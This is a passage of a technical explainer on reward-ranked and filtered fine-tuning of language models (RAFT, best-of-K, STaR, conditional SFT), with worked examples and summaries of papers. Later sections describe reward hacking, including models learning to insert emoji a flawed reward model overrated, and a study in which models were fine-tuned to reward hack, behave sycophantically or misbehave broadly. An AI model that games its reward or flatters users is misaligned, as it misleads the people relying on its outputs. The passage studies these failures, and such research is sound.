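In the four-response example with $K = 4$, if fine-tuning fits perfectly, the new model gives each response as often as the selection step keeps it. The selection step keeps A whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$. It keeps B when B appears and A doesn't, which happens with probability $0.8^4 - 0.55^4 = 0.32$. In the remaining 9% of cases, all four samples are C or D. These tie at a reward of 0, and a random choice between the samples keeps C about ten times as often as D.

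| | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| After round 1 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| After round 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The probability of the acceptable response B first rises and then falls almost to zero, although its reward is 0.6 throughout. At the start, B is usually sampled alongside C and D, and it is selected because its reward is higher than theirs. By the second round, A appears in almost every set of four and is selected instead. Because selection depends only on the ranking of rewards, the probabilities in the table would be identical if A's reward were 0.61 instead of 1.0, and the model would lose nearly all its variety for an improvement of 0.01.

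The KL penalty could slow this down, but its effect is abrupt in such a small example. With $\beta = 0.1$, the adjusted rewards in round 2 are 0.89 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.18 for C and D, which leaves the order and therefore the outcome unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, C and D rank first at 0.90 because they have become much rarer than they were, and the second round undoes the first.

If the model perfectly fits the distribution of selected responses in each round, two rounds with $K = 4$ have the same effect as one round with $K = 16$, because the best of four samples that are each the best of four is the best of sixteen. The two rounds need only eight samples per prompt instead of sixteen. In general, $R$ such rounds are equivalent to selecting the best of $K^R$ samples, so repeating a modest selection takes far fewer samples than making one extreme selection.

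Dong and colleagues give another reason to iterate. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the best of $K$ samples beats the average sample by at most

$$r_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}.$$

For $K = 4$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, this bound is 0.83, well above the actual gain of 0.43. It still limits how fast the benefit can grow, since going from 4 samples to 16 raises the bound by only 41%.

A second formula concerns how far best-of-$K$ moves from the model that produced the samples. Many papers give the KL divergence as

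$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In the example, it gives 0.64 for $K = 4$, where the true divergence is 0.55, and 1.84 for $K = 16$, where the true divergence is 1.47. As $K$ grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence can never exceed $\log 5 = 1.61$, its value when all the probability has moved to A.

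The formula is accurate when repeated samples are rare. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$, which is negligible for most long answers. The error can be large for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where the same answer recurs often. When the formula is accurate, keeping the best of 32 samples moves a model by about 2.5, which is small for such strict selection. Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-$K$ beats a single sample from the original model at most $K/(K+1)$ of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This limit is 80% for $K = 4$, and the example reaches 77%.

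### The 2023 experiment

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the dataset's preference pairs, and it ranked about 75% of held-out pairs correctly. Then they ran RAFT and PPO, each starting from the fine-tuned LLaMA model, and scored the resulting models on 4,608 held-out prompts.

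| Source of responses | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, rejected | 0.156 | – |
| Dataset, chosen | 1.873 | – |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| After SFT and RAFT ($K = 32$) | 2.294 | 4.031 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, measured here on the dataset's chosen responses, so a lower value means a closer fit. PPO and RAFT both raised reward but fit those responses somewhat less well, and the decline was slightly smaller for RAFT.

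RAFT's lead over PPO is less secure than it looks in the table. A second PPO run, with a weaker KL penalty, reached a reward of about 2.16, though its perplexity was worse at 4.469. RAFT with $K = 8$ at the same sampling temperature as the headline run scored 2.143, so it needed the larger $K$ to move clearly ahead. PPO also trained only low-rank adapters, the small sets of added weights used in Likra, because full training didn't fit in memory, while RAFT trained all the weights. A developer with that hardware can therefore use the comparison to choose a method, but can't tell how much of the difference comes from the algorithms and how much from the number of weights each could change.

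At a temperature of 0.85, the final reward rose from 2.180 for $K = 8$ to 2.251 for $K = 16$ and 2.329 for $K = 32$. Temperature mattered less. With $K = 8$, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the reward from 2.198 to 2.143 and made the vocabulary more varied. The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the reward somewhat, with little effect on perplexity.

The model fell far short of the perfect fitting in the worked example. With $K = 8$ and a temperature of 0.7, the RAFT model scored an average reward of 2.198 after all its rounds of training, while the best of eight samples from the initial SFT model already averaged 3.41. The gap appears at every setting of $K$ and temperature that Dong and colleagues list, though it is sometimes smaller. The model learns from one winning response to each of a few thousand prompts and has to generalize to prompts it has never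 seen, so much of the benefit of selection is lost. This may also explain why its responses stayed more varied than in the example. However, Dong and colleagues counted distinct words and word pairs across the test answers, and those counts can stay high even if repeated answers to the same prompt become nearly identical.

All these rewards come from the reward model that RAFT and PPO were both optimizing. A score above that of the dataset's chosen responses doesn't show that people would prefer the model's answers, so Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4 and seven people compare answers to 100 random prompts:

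| Comparison | GPT-4: win / lose / tie | People: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT ($K = 32$) against the main PPO run | 65 / 32 / 3 | 66 / 14 / 20 |
| RAFT ($K = 32$) against the higher-reward PPO run | 69 / 28 / 3 | 44 / 32 / 24 |
| RAFT ($K = 32$) against RAFT ($K = 8$) | 48 / 37 / 15 | 40 / 24 / 36 |

The results favour RAFT in every row, and they are better evidence than the rewards. But a 44 to 32 result among human judges could easily be chance, and the higher-reward PPO run did better against RAFT with those judges than the main PPO run did. RAFT's answers were also 22% longer on average than the main PPO run's. Judges often favour longer answers, although GPT-4 had instructions to ignore length.

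Training took about 5 hours with $K = 8$ and 7 hours with $K = 32$. The larger $K$ needed fewer rounds, 10 to 12 instead of 15 to 18, which offset part of the extra generation. The fastest PPO configuration took 8.7 hours, even though it trained only adapters.

### Which samples to keep and which model to retrain

RAFT belongs to an older family of methods, often called expert iteration. In these methods, a slow procedure finds better answers than the model's first attempt, and training teaches the model to give them directly. The slow procedure was a search through possible moves in game-playing programs, and for language models it is usually repeated sampling followed by a filter.

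*STaR* (2022) applied this to reasoning problems with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and training keeps only the reasoning that ends in the correct answer. For problems the model gets wrong, a step called rationalization gives it the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, both kinds of reasoning go into the same training set. STaR fine-tunes the original base model in every round, whereas RAFT continues from the latest model. Restarting from the base model keeps the side effects of repeated fine-tuning from building up, but the model has to relearn everything each round.

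Keeping every correct sample, instead of only the best one, removes incorrect responses but preserves the relative probabilities of the correct ones. If a checker accepts A and B but rejects C and D, and the model fits the accepted samples perfectly, A ends up with probability 0.44 and B with 0.56, the same ratio as before. Further rounds don't change these probabilities. The method therefore preserves more variety than RAFT, but it never raises A's probability relative to B's, even though A is better.

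ReST (reinforced self-training) selects samples with a reward threshold instead of a ranking. It generates a large dataset, then fine-tunes several times on the samples above the threshold, raising the threshold each time, before generating new data. This requires less sampling, though later passes train on responses from an increasingly outdated version of the model.

RRHF appeared at about the same time as RAFT. According to Dong and colleagues, RRHF collects responses from many sources, while RAFT mainly uses the model's own. RRHF's loss also includes a ranking term that penalizes the model for giving a worse response a higher average log-probability than a better one, which provides a negative signal that pure filtering lacks.

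A model can learn more from a stronger model's samples than from its own. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is smaller and older than LLaMA-7B. Its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.210 when it learned from its own best samples and to 0.739 when it learned from LLaMA-7B's. Meta also used best-of-$K$ samples as targets for further fine-tuning of Llama 2, as Beirami and colleagues note, and Llama 2 became one of the most widely used open models of 2023.

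### Filtering as reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1

The reinforcement learning update multiplies each response's SFT step by the response's advantage. If we replace the advantage with the raw reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, wrong samples contribute nothing and correct ones each contribute an ordinary SFT step. *STaR* points out that its filter does this. Training on only the correct samples is therefore a policy gradient method, as long as the samples come from the current model.

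For a single step on fresh samples, fine-tuning only on correct responses gives the same average update as a method that also pushes wrong responses down. Suppose again that the checker accepts A and B, so that the average reward is 0.45. SFT on the correct samples changes the logits of A, B, C and D by amounts proportional to +0.11, +0.14, −0.23 and −0.02. Reinforcement learning with advantages of +0.55 for correct samples and −0.45 for wrong ones gives the same four numbers on average. The softmax already lowers C under SFT, and subtracting the average reward in reinforcement learning makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

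The methods diverge when training continues on the same batch. SFT then converges to a fixed target, the mixture of responses that passed the filter. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the trade-off in dropping the negative examples. Dropping them puts an upper limit on the objective, which protects the model from the collapse that lowering the probability of wrong responses without limit can cause. It also discourages the model from moving far from the policy that generated the samples, which limits progress until new samples are drawn.

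Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, state the connection as a bound. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model that generated the samples, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $J(\theta)$ for its average reward. Reweighting the samples gives

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

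Since $z \ge 1 + \log z$ for any positive $z$, it follows that

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is the filtered SFT objective, up to a constant factor. SFT on correct samples therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound equals the true value when the two models are equal and falls further below it as they diverge. When the model in the example has fitted the accepted samples perfectly, its true average reward on this scale is 1, while the bound is 0.81.

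Qin and Springenberg use a choice between two levers to show how this looseness can hurt performance. Pulling the left lever wins half the time, and pulling the right one always wins. A reference policy pulls each equally often, so successful pulls of the right lever outnumber successful pulls of the left by two to one. A model that imitates the successes pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its games, though it could win them all by always pulling the right lever. This happens because the filter discards the left lever's failures and treats its successes the same as the right lever's. Filtering and training on new samples from the improved model would help, reducing the left lever's share of pulls from 1/3 to 1/5 after another round and to 1/9 after the next.

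Their alternative, importance-weighted SFT, gets the missing information without new samples. It multiplies each kept example's loss by $q(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. The reference probability shows how often the reference policy tried each lever, so dividing by it turns counts of successes into success rates. In the two-lever problem, this recovers the best policy. The weights can become extreme for long responses, so Qin and Springenberg limit their size.

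Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, standard SFT on this data scored 56.7% and the weighted version scored 66.7%, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.1%, and on the easier MATH 500 it barely changed. The solutions came from one of Google's Gemini models. Qin and Springenberg couldn't see that model's probabilities, so they used the starting Qwen model as a stand-in for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The link to the theory is therefore weaker here than for a model trained on its own samples.

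Graded scores helped in their experiments with simulated robots. On one walking task with mixed-quality data, SFT on the top tenth of attempts scored 58.8. Sampling better attempts more often raised this to 66.2, and importance weights raised it to 75.8. The best of the reinforcement learning algorithms they list reached 81.8. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) analyses Dynamic Fine-Tuning as a form of reward-weighted training and reports that it improves results on some reasoning tasks but is unstable on others.

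### Image and molecule generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The probability of a finished image is intractable to compute, which rules out the usual KL penalty. Filtering doesn't need these probabilities, and Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that it applies a KL penalty implicitly. They group RAFT, best-of-$K$ and similar filters under the name GRAFT and prove that the accepted samples follow the distribution that maximizes a reshaped version of the reward minus a KL penalty.

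For the four responses, with the penalty's weight set to 1, the first round of best-of-4 acts as if A were worth 0.84 more than B. In the second round, measured against the model at the start of that round, the gap is 2.93. The gap grows although the ratings stay the same, because the reshaped reward depends on how a response compares with everything else the model produces, and the first round changed how often the model produces each response.

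Anil and colleagues also adjust the reward to preserve variety. When generating molecules, they accept only one copy of each stable structure, which lowers the effective reward for structures the model already produces often. A developer could do the same for text if a program could recognize when two answers are essentially the same.

P-GRAFT fine-tunes only the early, noisy part of generation and leaves the rest to the original model. A half-formed image predicts the final reward less reliably, but the distribution of noisier images is simpler to learn. On Stable Diffusion 2, P-GRAFT improved a measure of how well images match their prompts by 8.81% over the base model and beat policy gradient methods. In the original RAFT experiments, Dong and colleagues used the method to restore Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to make small images. RAFT raised an automatic aesthetic score from 4.63 to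 6.14 in 8.4 minutes on one GPU, while DDPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for diffusion models, took 415 minutes to reach similar quality.

### Filtering between stages of reinforcement learning

RAFT began as a replacement for PPO, but developers now often combine filtering with reinforcement learning. *Agent Q* (2024), which trained web-browsing agents, treated filtered fine-tuning mostly as a baseline because it tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, especially on reasoning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists successful attempts by stronger models and repeated fine-tuning on a model's own output as the two main sources of data for the SFT that commonly precedes reinforcement learning.

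DeepSeek-R1 applied the filter midway through training, after an earlier stage of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a vision-language model for robots, describes the same scheme in detail. A first stage of reinforcement learning produces a model that reasons well. That model writes four solutions to each question from a large pool, and the developers filter them in three steps. First, the answer has to pass the same check that supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. A language model then rejects reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or unconnected to the image. Finally, the developers favour questions on which the remaining solutions agree, to avoid lucky guesses.

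About a million examples pass the filter. The developers use these solutions, together with ordinary question-and-answer data, to fine-tune the pretrained checkpoint rather than the model that wrote them, because that model has become too narrow by the end of reinforcement learning. They then run a second stage of reinforcement learning. They judged one cycle to be enough. The finished model ranked first among models of similar size on 19 of 38 benchmarks, but that result reflects the whole pipeline, so we can't tell from it how much the filtering contributed.

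*CUA-Master* (November 2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, filters repeatedly before any reinforcement learning. In each round it collects new attempts that pass a check, adds them to all the earlier ones and fine-tunes again from the same base checkpoint, to avoid what it calls "optimization drift". Reinforcement learning comes last, once further rounds of SFT stop helping, with rewards from programs that check whether the agent completed the task.

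## Where filtering by reward goes wrong

Filtering can only reinforce responses that the model already produces and that score highly on the reward. Training therefore gains nothing from a problem the model never solves, and the model learns mistakes when a bad response gets the highest reward. Filtering can also change behaviour that nobody meant to select for.

### Problems the model can't yet solve

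If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all $K$ samples fail is $0.99^K$, which is 92% for $K = 8$ and 72% for $K = 32$. When all the samples fail, a checker that accepts only correct answers drops the problem from that round. With a reward model the outcome can be worse, because RAFT keeps the highest-scoring failure and trains on it as if it were a good response. Easy problems also dominate the training set. With eight samples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies 7.2 correct solutions on average, and one that it solves 1% of the time supplies 0.08.

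Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, describe how they handled this imbalance in a model for the mathematics section of India's engineering entrance exam. They merged three open models with 7 billion parameters each and sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions:

| Correct solutions out of 4 | Questions | Share of correct solutions | Share of SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
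| 4 | 67,247 | 80% | 29% |
| 3 | 12,643 | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | 9,066 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 9,647 | 3% | 10% |
| 0 | 31,470 | 0% | 0% |

The shares in the last two columns differ because SFT used only a tenth of the solutions to questions that the model solved every time. Nearly a quarter of the questions had no correct solution, and Rastogi and colleagues saved them for reinforcement learning. A GRPO group in which every answer is wrong also gives no signal, so they increased the group size from 8 to as many as 64 when the average reward was low. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 contains at least one correct solution 47% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of 8. They also filtered out problems that were still too hard, so some of the saved questions may never have contributed. The finished model scored 86.0% and 90.2% on two sessions of the 2025 exam, but these scores reflect the merging,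 the SFT and the reinforcement learning together.

A simpler remedy is to draw more samples for problems where the first ones fail. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every problem two attempts, then ten more if both fail, then another hundred if those fail too. A problem with a 1% success rate has a 68% chance of being solved at least once in the 112 attempts, while an easy problem usually needs only two.

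Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, derive the number of samples from a formula. Several of them had worked on RAFT, and they call the new version GVM-RAFT. Their starting point is that a prompt with few accepted samples gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which training should move. If the model solves prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$ and draws $n_i$ samples, the variance of that estimate is at most

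$$\frac{G_i^2}{p_i\, n_i},$$

where $G_i$ measures the typical size of the gradient on a correct response. Minimizing the sum over all prompts, for a fixed total number of samples, gives $n_i \propto G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. If the gradients are equally large, a prompt with a 4% success rate gets four times as many samples as one with a 64% success rate. The easier prompt still supplies more correct solutions, but only four times as many instead of sixteen.

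This rule would spend enormous effort on prompts that are beyond the model or have a wrong reference answer. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha / p_i^{\beta-1}}}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, the allocation peaks at a success rate of about 3%. A prompt with a success rate of 0.1% gets a quarter as many samples as one at the peak.

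GVM-RAFT has to estimate each prompt's success rate from trial samples. If every trial fails, the estimate is zero and the prompt gets no more samples until the next estimate. At a true success rate of 1%, even 32 trials will all fail 72% of the time. The method therefore helps with problems the model solves occasionally but does little for those it almost never solves.

Yao and colleagues applied the allocation rule to GRPO and to RAFT++, a version of RAFT that borrows PPO's limit on the size of updates. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

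| Model | Algorithm | Equal samples | GVM allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | RAFT++ | 36.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 38.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++ | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 49.1% | 49.9% |

The smaller model improved by two to three points, and the larger one hardly changed. RAFT++ also converged two to four times faster on the smaller model, but this speedup is measured in training updates and excludes the compute used to generate the trial samples.

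*Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which applies adaptive sampling to reinforcement learning, reports gains of 37 to 39 points on prompts that the base model rarely or never solved. Those prompts came from the training set, so the gains show that extra samples help a model learn hard problems but don't show whether the learning carries over to new ones. In the paper's comparison, DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that tends to discard prompts with high success rates, lowered accuracy on easy prompts. This is a reason to keep some easy prompts, as Rastogi and colleagues did.

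Another option is to give the model the answer as a hint, as *STaR* does. In preliminary experiments by Yao and colleagues, models given such hints often wrote faulty reasoning and then stated the correct answer. A filter that checks only the answer accepts these solutions.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning when they are given no hint. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write eight solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems. About 78% of the solutions ended in the correct answer. A program then recomputed the arithmetic and checked for contradictory intermediate values and impossible quantities, such as a negative number of people. About 34% of the solutions with correct answers failed at least one check. In one illustration, a solution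 states that 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the right answer, 45.

Zhang then ran five rounds of filtering and fine-tuning, starting from an accuracy of 80.5%. With the step checks, accuracy rose every round and reached 91.0%. With a check on the answer alone, it peaked at 86.6% in the third round and then fell to 85.8%. With one random sample per problem and no check, it fell to 73.2%. The pattern was similar on a harder mathematics benchmark, where the final scores were 51.2% with the step checks and 46.2% with the answer check.

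The checks may have partly taught the step-checked model to write out its arithmetic, which could improve accuracy by itself. By the last round, its solutions contained an average of 5.8 calculations that the program could read, compared with 4.4 for the answer-checked model. The checks also let through solutions in which up to a fifth of the readable calculations were wrong. When Zhang also used the flawed solutions as rejected responses in DPO, accuracy rose by another 0.2 points, less than the variation between repeated evaluations.

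### Why the highest score is usually too high

For most requests to an assistant, no program can recompute the steps, so the filter depends on a reward model, which makes errors. Choosing the highest of $K$ scores favours responses that the reward model overrates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose that all $K$ responses are equally good and that the reward model adds a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The errors average zero overall, but the chosen response's error averages 1.03 for $K = 4$ and 2.07 for $K = 32$.

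Overestimation doesn't necessarily make the selected responses worse. If true quality is also normally distributed and varies as much as the error does, about half of the winner's lead in score comes from higher quality. Quality then keeps rising with $K$, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls when bad responses are over-represented among the very highest scores.

In the four-response example, suppose that the reward model gives the nonsense response D a score of 1.1, just above A's 1.0, and scores the others correctly. Best-of-$K$ then gives:

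| $K$ | Chance of keeping D | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.19 |

The true reward rises at first because A and B displace C, and then falls because D displaces A. Choosing a small $K$ doesn't protect a method that repeats the selection. With perfect fitting, two rounds with $K = 4$ are again equivalent to one with $K = 16$. The true reward therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.65 after the first round, then falls to 0.44 after the second and 0.04 after the third, while the average score keeps rising.

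Khalaf and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the rewards, that the true reward changes direction at most once as $K$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the outcome to a contest between the best-scoring correct response and the best-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the average scores of correct and wrong responses matter most. With many samples, the spread matters more, because the group with the wider spread produces more extreme scores. If correct responses have a higher mean score but wrong ones have a larger standard deviation, the highest wrong score catches up at roughly

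$$K^\star = e^{d^2/2},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two standard deviations. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for wrong ones, $K^\star$ is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, $K^\star$ is about 3,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore make a safe $K$ look dangerous, or the reverse.

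Yano and colleagues propose to stop sampling early by fitting two bell curves to the scores and treating the higher one as the correct responses. This needs no labels, but it fails if the reward model prefers wrong responses on average. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of true ratings to choose $K$, or to soften the selection so that the probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. In one test, they made the reward model wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft selection then gave an average true reward about 10% higher than strict selection once $K$ reached about 50. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that using several reward models together reduces the problem without eliminating it and takes more compute. Researchers developed these remedies mainly for choosing a response to show a user. In fine-tuning, a wrong choice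 also affects the samples in the next round.

### Does ranking or inspection protect RAFT?

The noise test by Dong and colleagues supports their view that ranking makes RAFT robust. In one version, they added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. In two others, they left about 80% of the scores unchanged and added noise and a shift between −0.75 and 1 to the rest, choosing the shift either once per prompt or separately for each response. A rough calculation shows why even noise on every score did little damage. Before training, a single sample scored about 0.8 on average and the best of 32 scored 3.4. If the scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.3. With the added noise, selection would still pick a response about 2.1 points above the average, compared with 2.7 without it.

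None of this noise depended on what a response said. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a reward's errors matter when they do depend on it. A reward that is wrong by a constant still ranks responses correctly, but even a small error does harm if it favours the behaviour that optimization increases. The paper cites a prompt experiment in which one change raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations had copied the expected vocabulary, and the model was no more precise at finding defects.

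Dong and colleagues also tested this kind of error and found that RAFT was vulnerable to it. They treated their usual reward model as the true reward and trained against two weaker reward models, based on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-1.3B. Under both RAFT and PPO, the true reward rose and then fell while the weaker model's score kept rising or levelled off. RAFT's true reward peaked higher than PPO's, but then dropped sharply with the GPT-2 reward model. The decline was much smaller with the more accurate GPT-Neo model. The true reward typically began to fall when the weaker model's score levelled off or rose more slowly. RAFT's usual rule is to train until the average reward levels off, so training may stop too late.

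Dong and colleagues also argue that people can catch such problems by inspecting the filtered responses before training, which is a practical advantage of keeping selection and training separate. In an early experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave high scores to responses with emoji and the "#" symbol, and the language model soon put them at random places in its responses. Dong and colleagues found the problem because the filtered data became less varied, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples. Emoji are easy to spot, but a reader would have to check the arithmetic to catch a wrong calculation behind a right answer, and RAFT selects 2,048 responses in each round.

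### Sycophancy after rejection sampling

Inspection is harder still when each selected response looks acceptable and the problem is a tendency across many of them. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied how several kinds of self-training affect such tendencies. They first fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 models in all:

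- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment*: harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one, such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation*: relying on a misleading cue, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

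In the main experiments, most of the methods had each model generate responses to new prompts, selected or revised them without human labels, and fine-tuned the model on the results. The selection usually relied on the model's own confidence or judgment. An additional test was closer to RAFT. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters generated several responses to each prompt, a separate reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) scored them, and SFT used the highest-scoring one. With five random seeds per model, this gave 20 runs for each kind of misbehaviour:

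| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | Average change in rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 points | 0.263 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 points | 0.041 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 points | 0.503 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 points | 0.0004 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if increases and decreases were equally likely. The fall in reward hacking is not significant, since 13 heads in 20 coin tosses would not be unusual. The result for emergent misalignment is weak after correcting for the four tests. Only the result for sycophancy is clear, and the average increase was small. The count also treats a run with no change as one in which sycophancy did not fall.

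The reward model may have scored agreeable responses higher, but a control experiment suggests that selection is only part of the explanation. Africa and Mani fine-tuned the same four models on one unscored response per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, about as much as with the reward model, so training on the models' own output could account for that reduction. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas it rose by 1.5 points with the reward model. Selection therefore probably contributed to the rise, though the two procedures also sampled responses differently.

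According to Africa and Mani, choosing the highest-scoring of $K$ responses makes a bad behaviour more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. A larger $K$ strengthens the effect in either direction. A developer can check for this before training by sorting sampled responses by score and measuring how often the behaviour occurs at each level. In most of the cases they examined, the rate hardly varied with the score even though training changed the behaviour considerably, so the check can miss effects that come from self-training itself.

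Results for small models may not hold for larger ones. The main experiments used the models' own signals or a small ranking model instead of Skywork. In these experiments, reward hacking fell in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but rose in all ten runs at 70 billion, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani call the results at 70 billion exploratory because they ran only one seed per configuration. They recommend testing for misbehaviour both before and after this kind of training, on models of the size developers intend to deploy.

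## Training on good and bad responses with a quality label

Where reward-ranked fine-tuning discards all but the best samples, conditional SFT keeps every response and puts a label such as "good" or "bad" before it. Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, with the label $c$ as part of the prompt:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c).$$

When the model is in use, the developer adds "good" to every prompt. Training also makes bad responses more probable, but only after the label "bad". Chain of Hindsight used conditional SFT as a baseline, but the idea is older and comes from reinforcement learning for robots and games.

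### From missed goals to reward labels

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another. The failed attempt still shows how to reach the second spot. Hindsight Experience Replay (2017) stores the attempt again with the goal changed to where the block ended up, so the arm also learns from its failures. Changing the goal is easy when it is a set of coordinates, but harder when it is a verbal instruction that has to be rewritten. *HIGhER* (Cideron and Seurin, 2019) automated the rewriting for an agent in a simulated world. The system learned from successful attempts which instructions fit which outcomes, then wrote new instructions for the failed ones.

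A policy can also train on an attempt's total reward, called its return, as if it were a goal. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trains a sequence model on rewards, states and actions. To use the model, the developer specifies a high return, and the model generates actions that fit it. *RvS* (2021) puts goals and rewards in one framework, in which a policy chooses actions given the current state and a desired outcome, either a goal or an average reward.

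*Quark* (2022) applied this to text. It samples from a language model, sorts the samples into $K$ groups by reward and adds $K$ new tokens to the vocabulary, one per group. It then trains the model on each sample with the group's token in front of the prompt, using a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. To get new samples, it prompts the model with the highest group's token, then repeats the process. Like RAFT, Quark trains the model on its own improving samples, but it also includes the weaker ones. Its applications included making a model's text less toxic and less negative.

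### What a perfect fit would give

If the model fits the labelled data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives its behaviour when the prompt asks for "good":

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy that produced the data. Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by its chance of a good rating, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for numerical returns.

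In the four-response example, we can read the reward as the chance of a "good" rating. Raters then always approve of A, approve of B 60% of the time, and never approve of C or D. Overall, 35% of samples get the label "good".

| Label in the prompt | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Good" | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
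| "Bad" | 0 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

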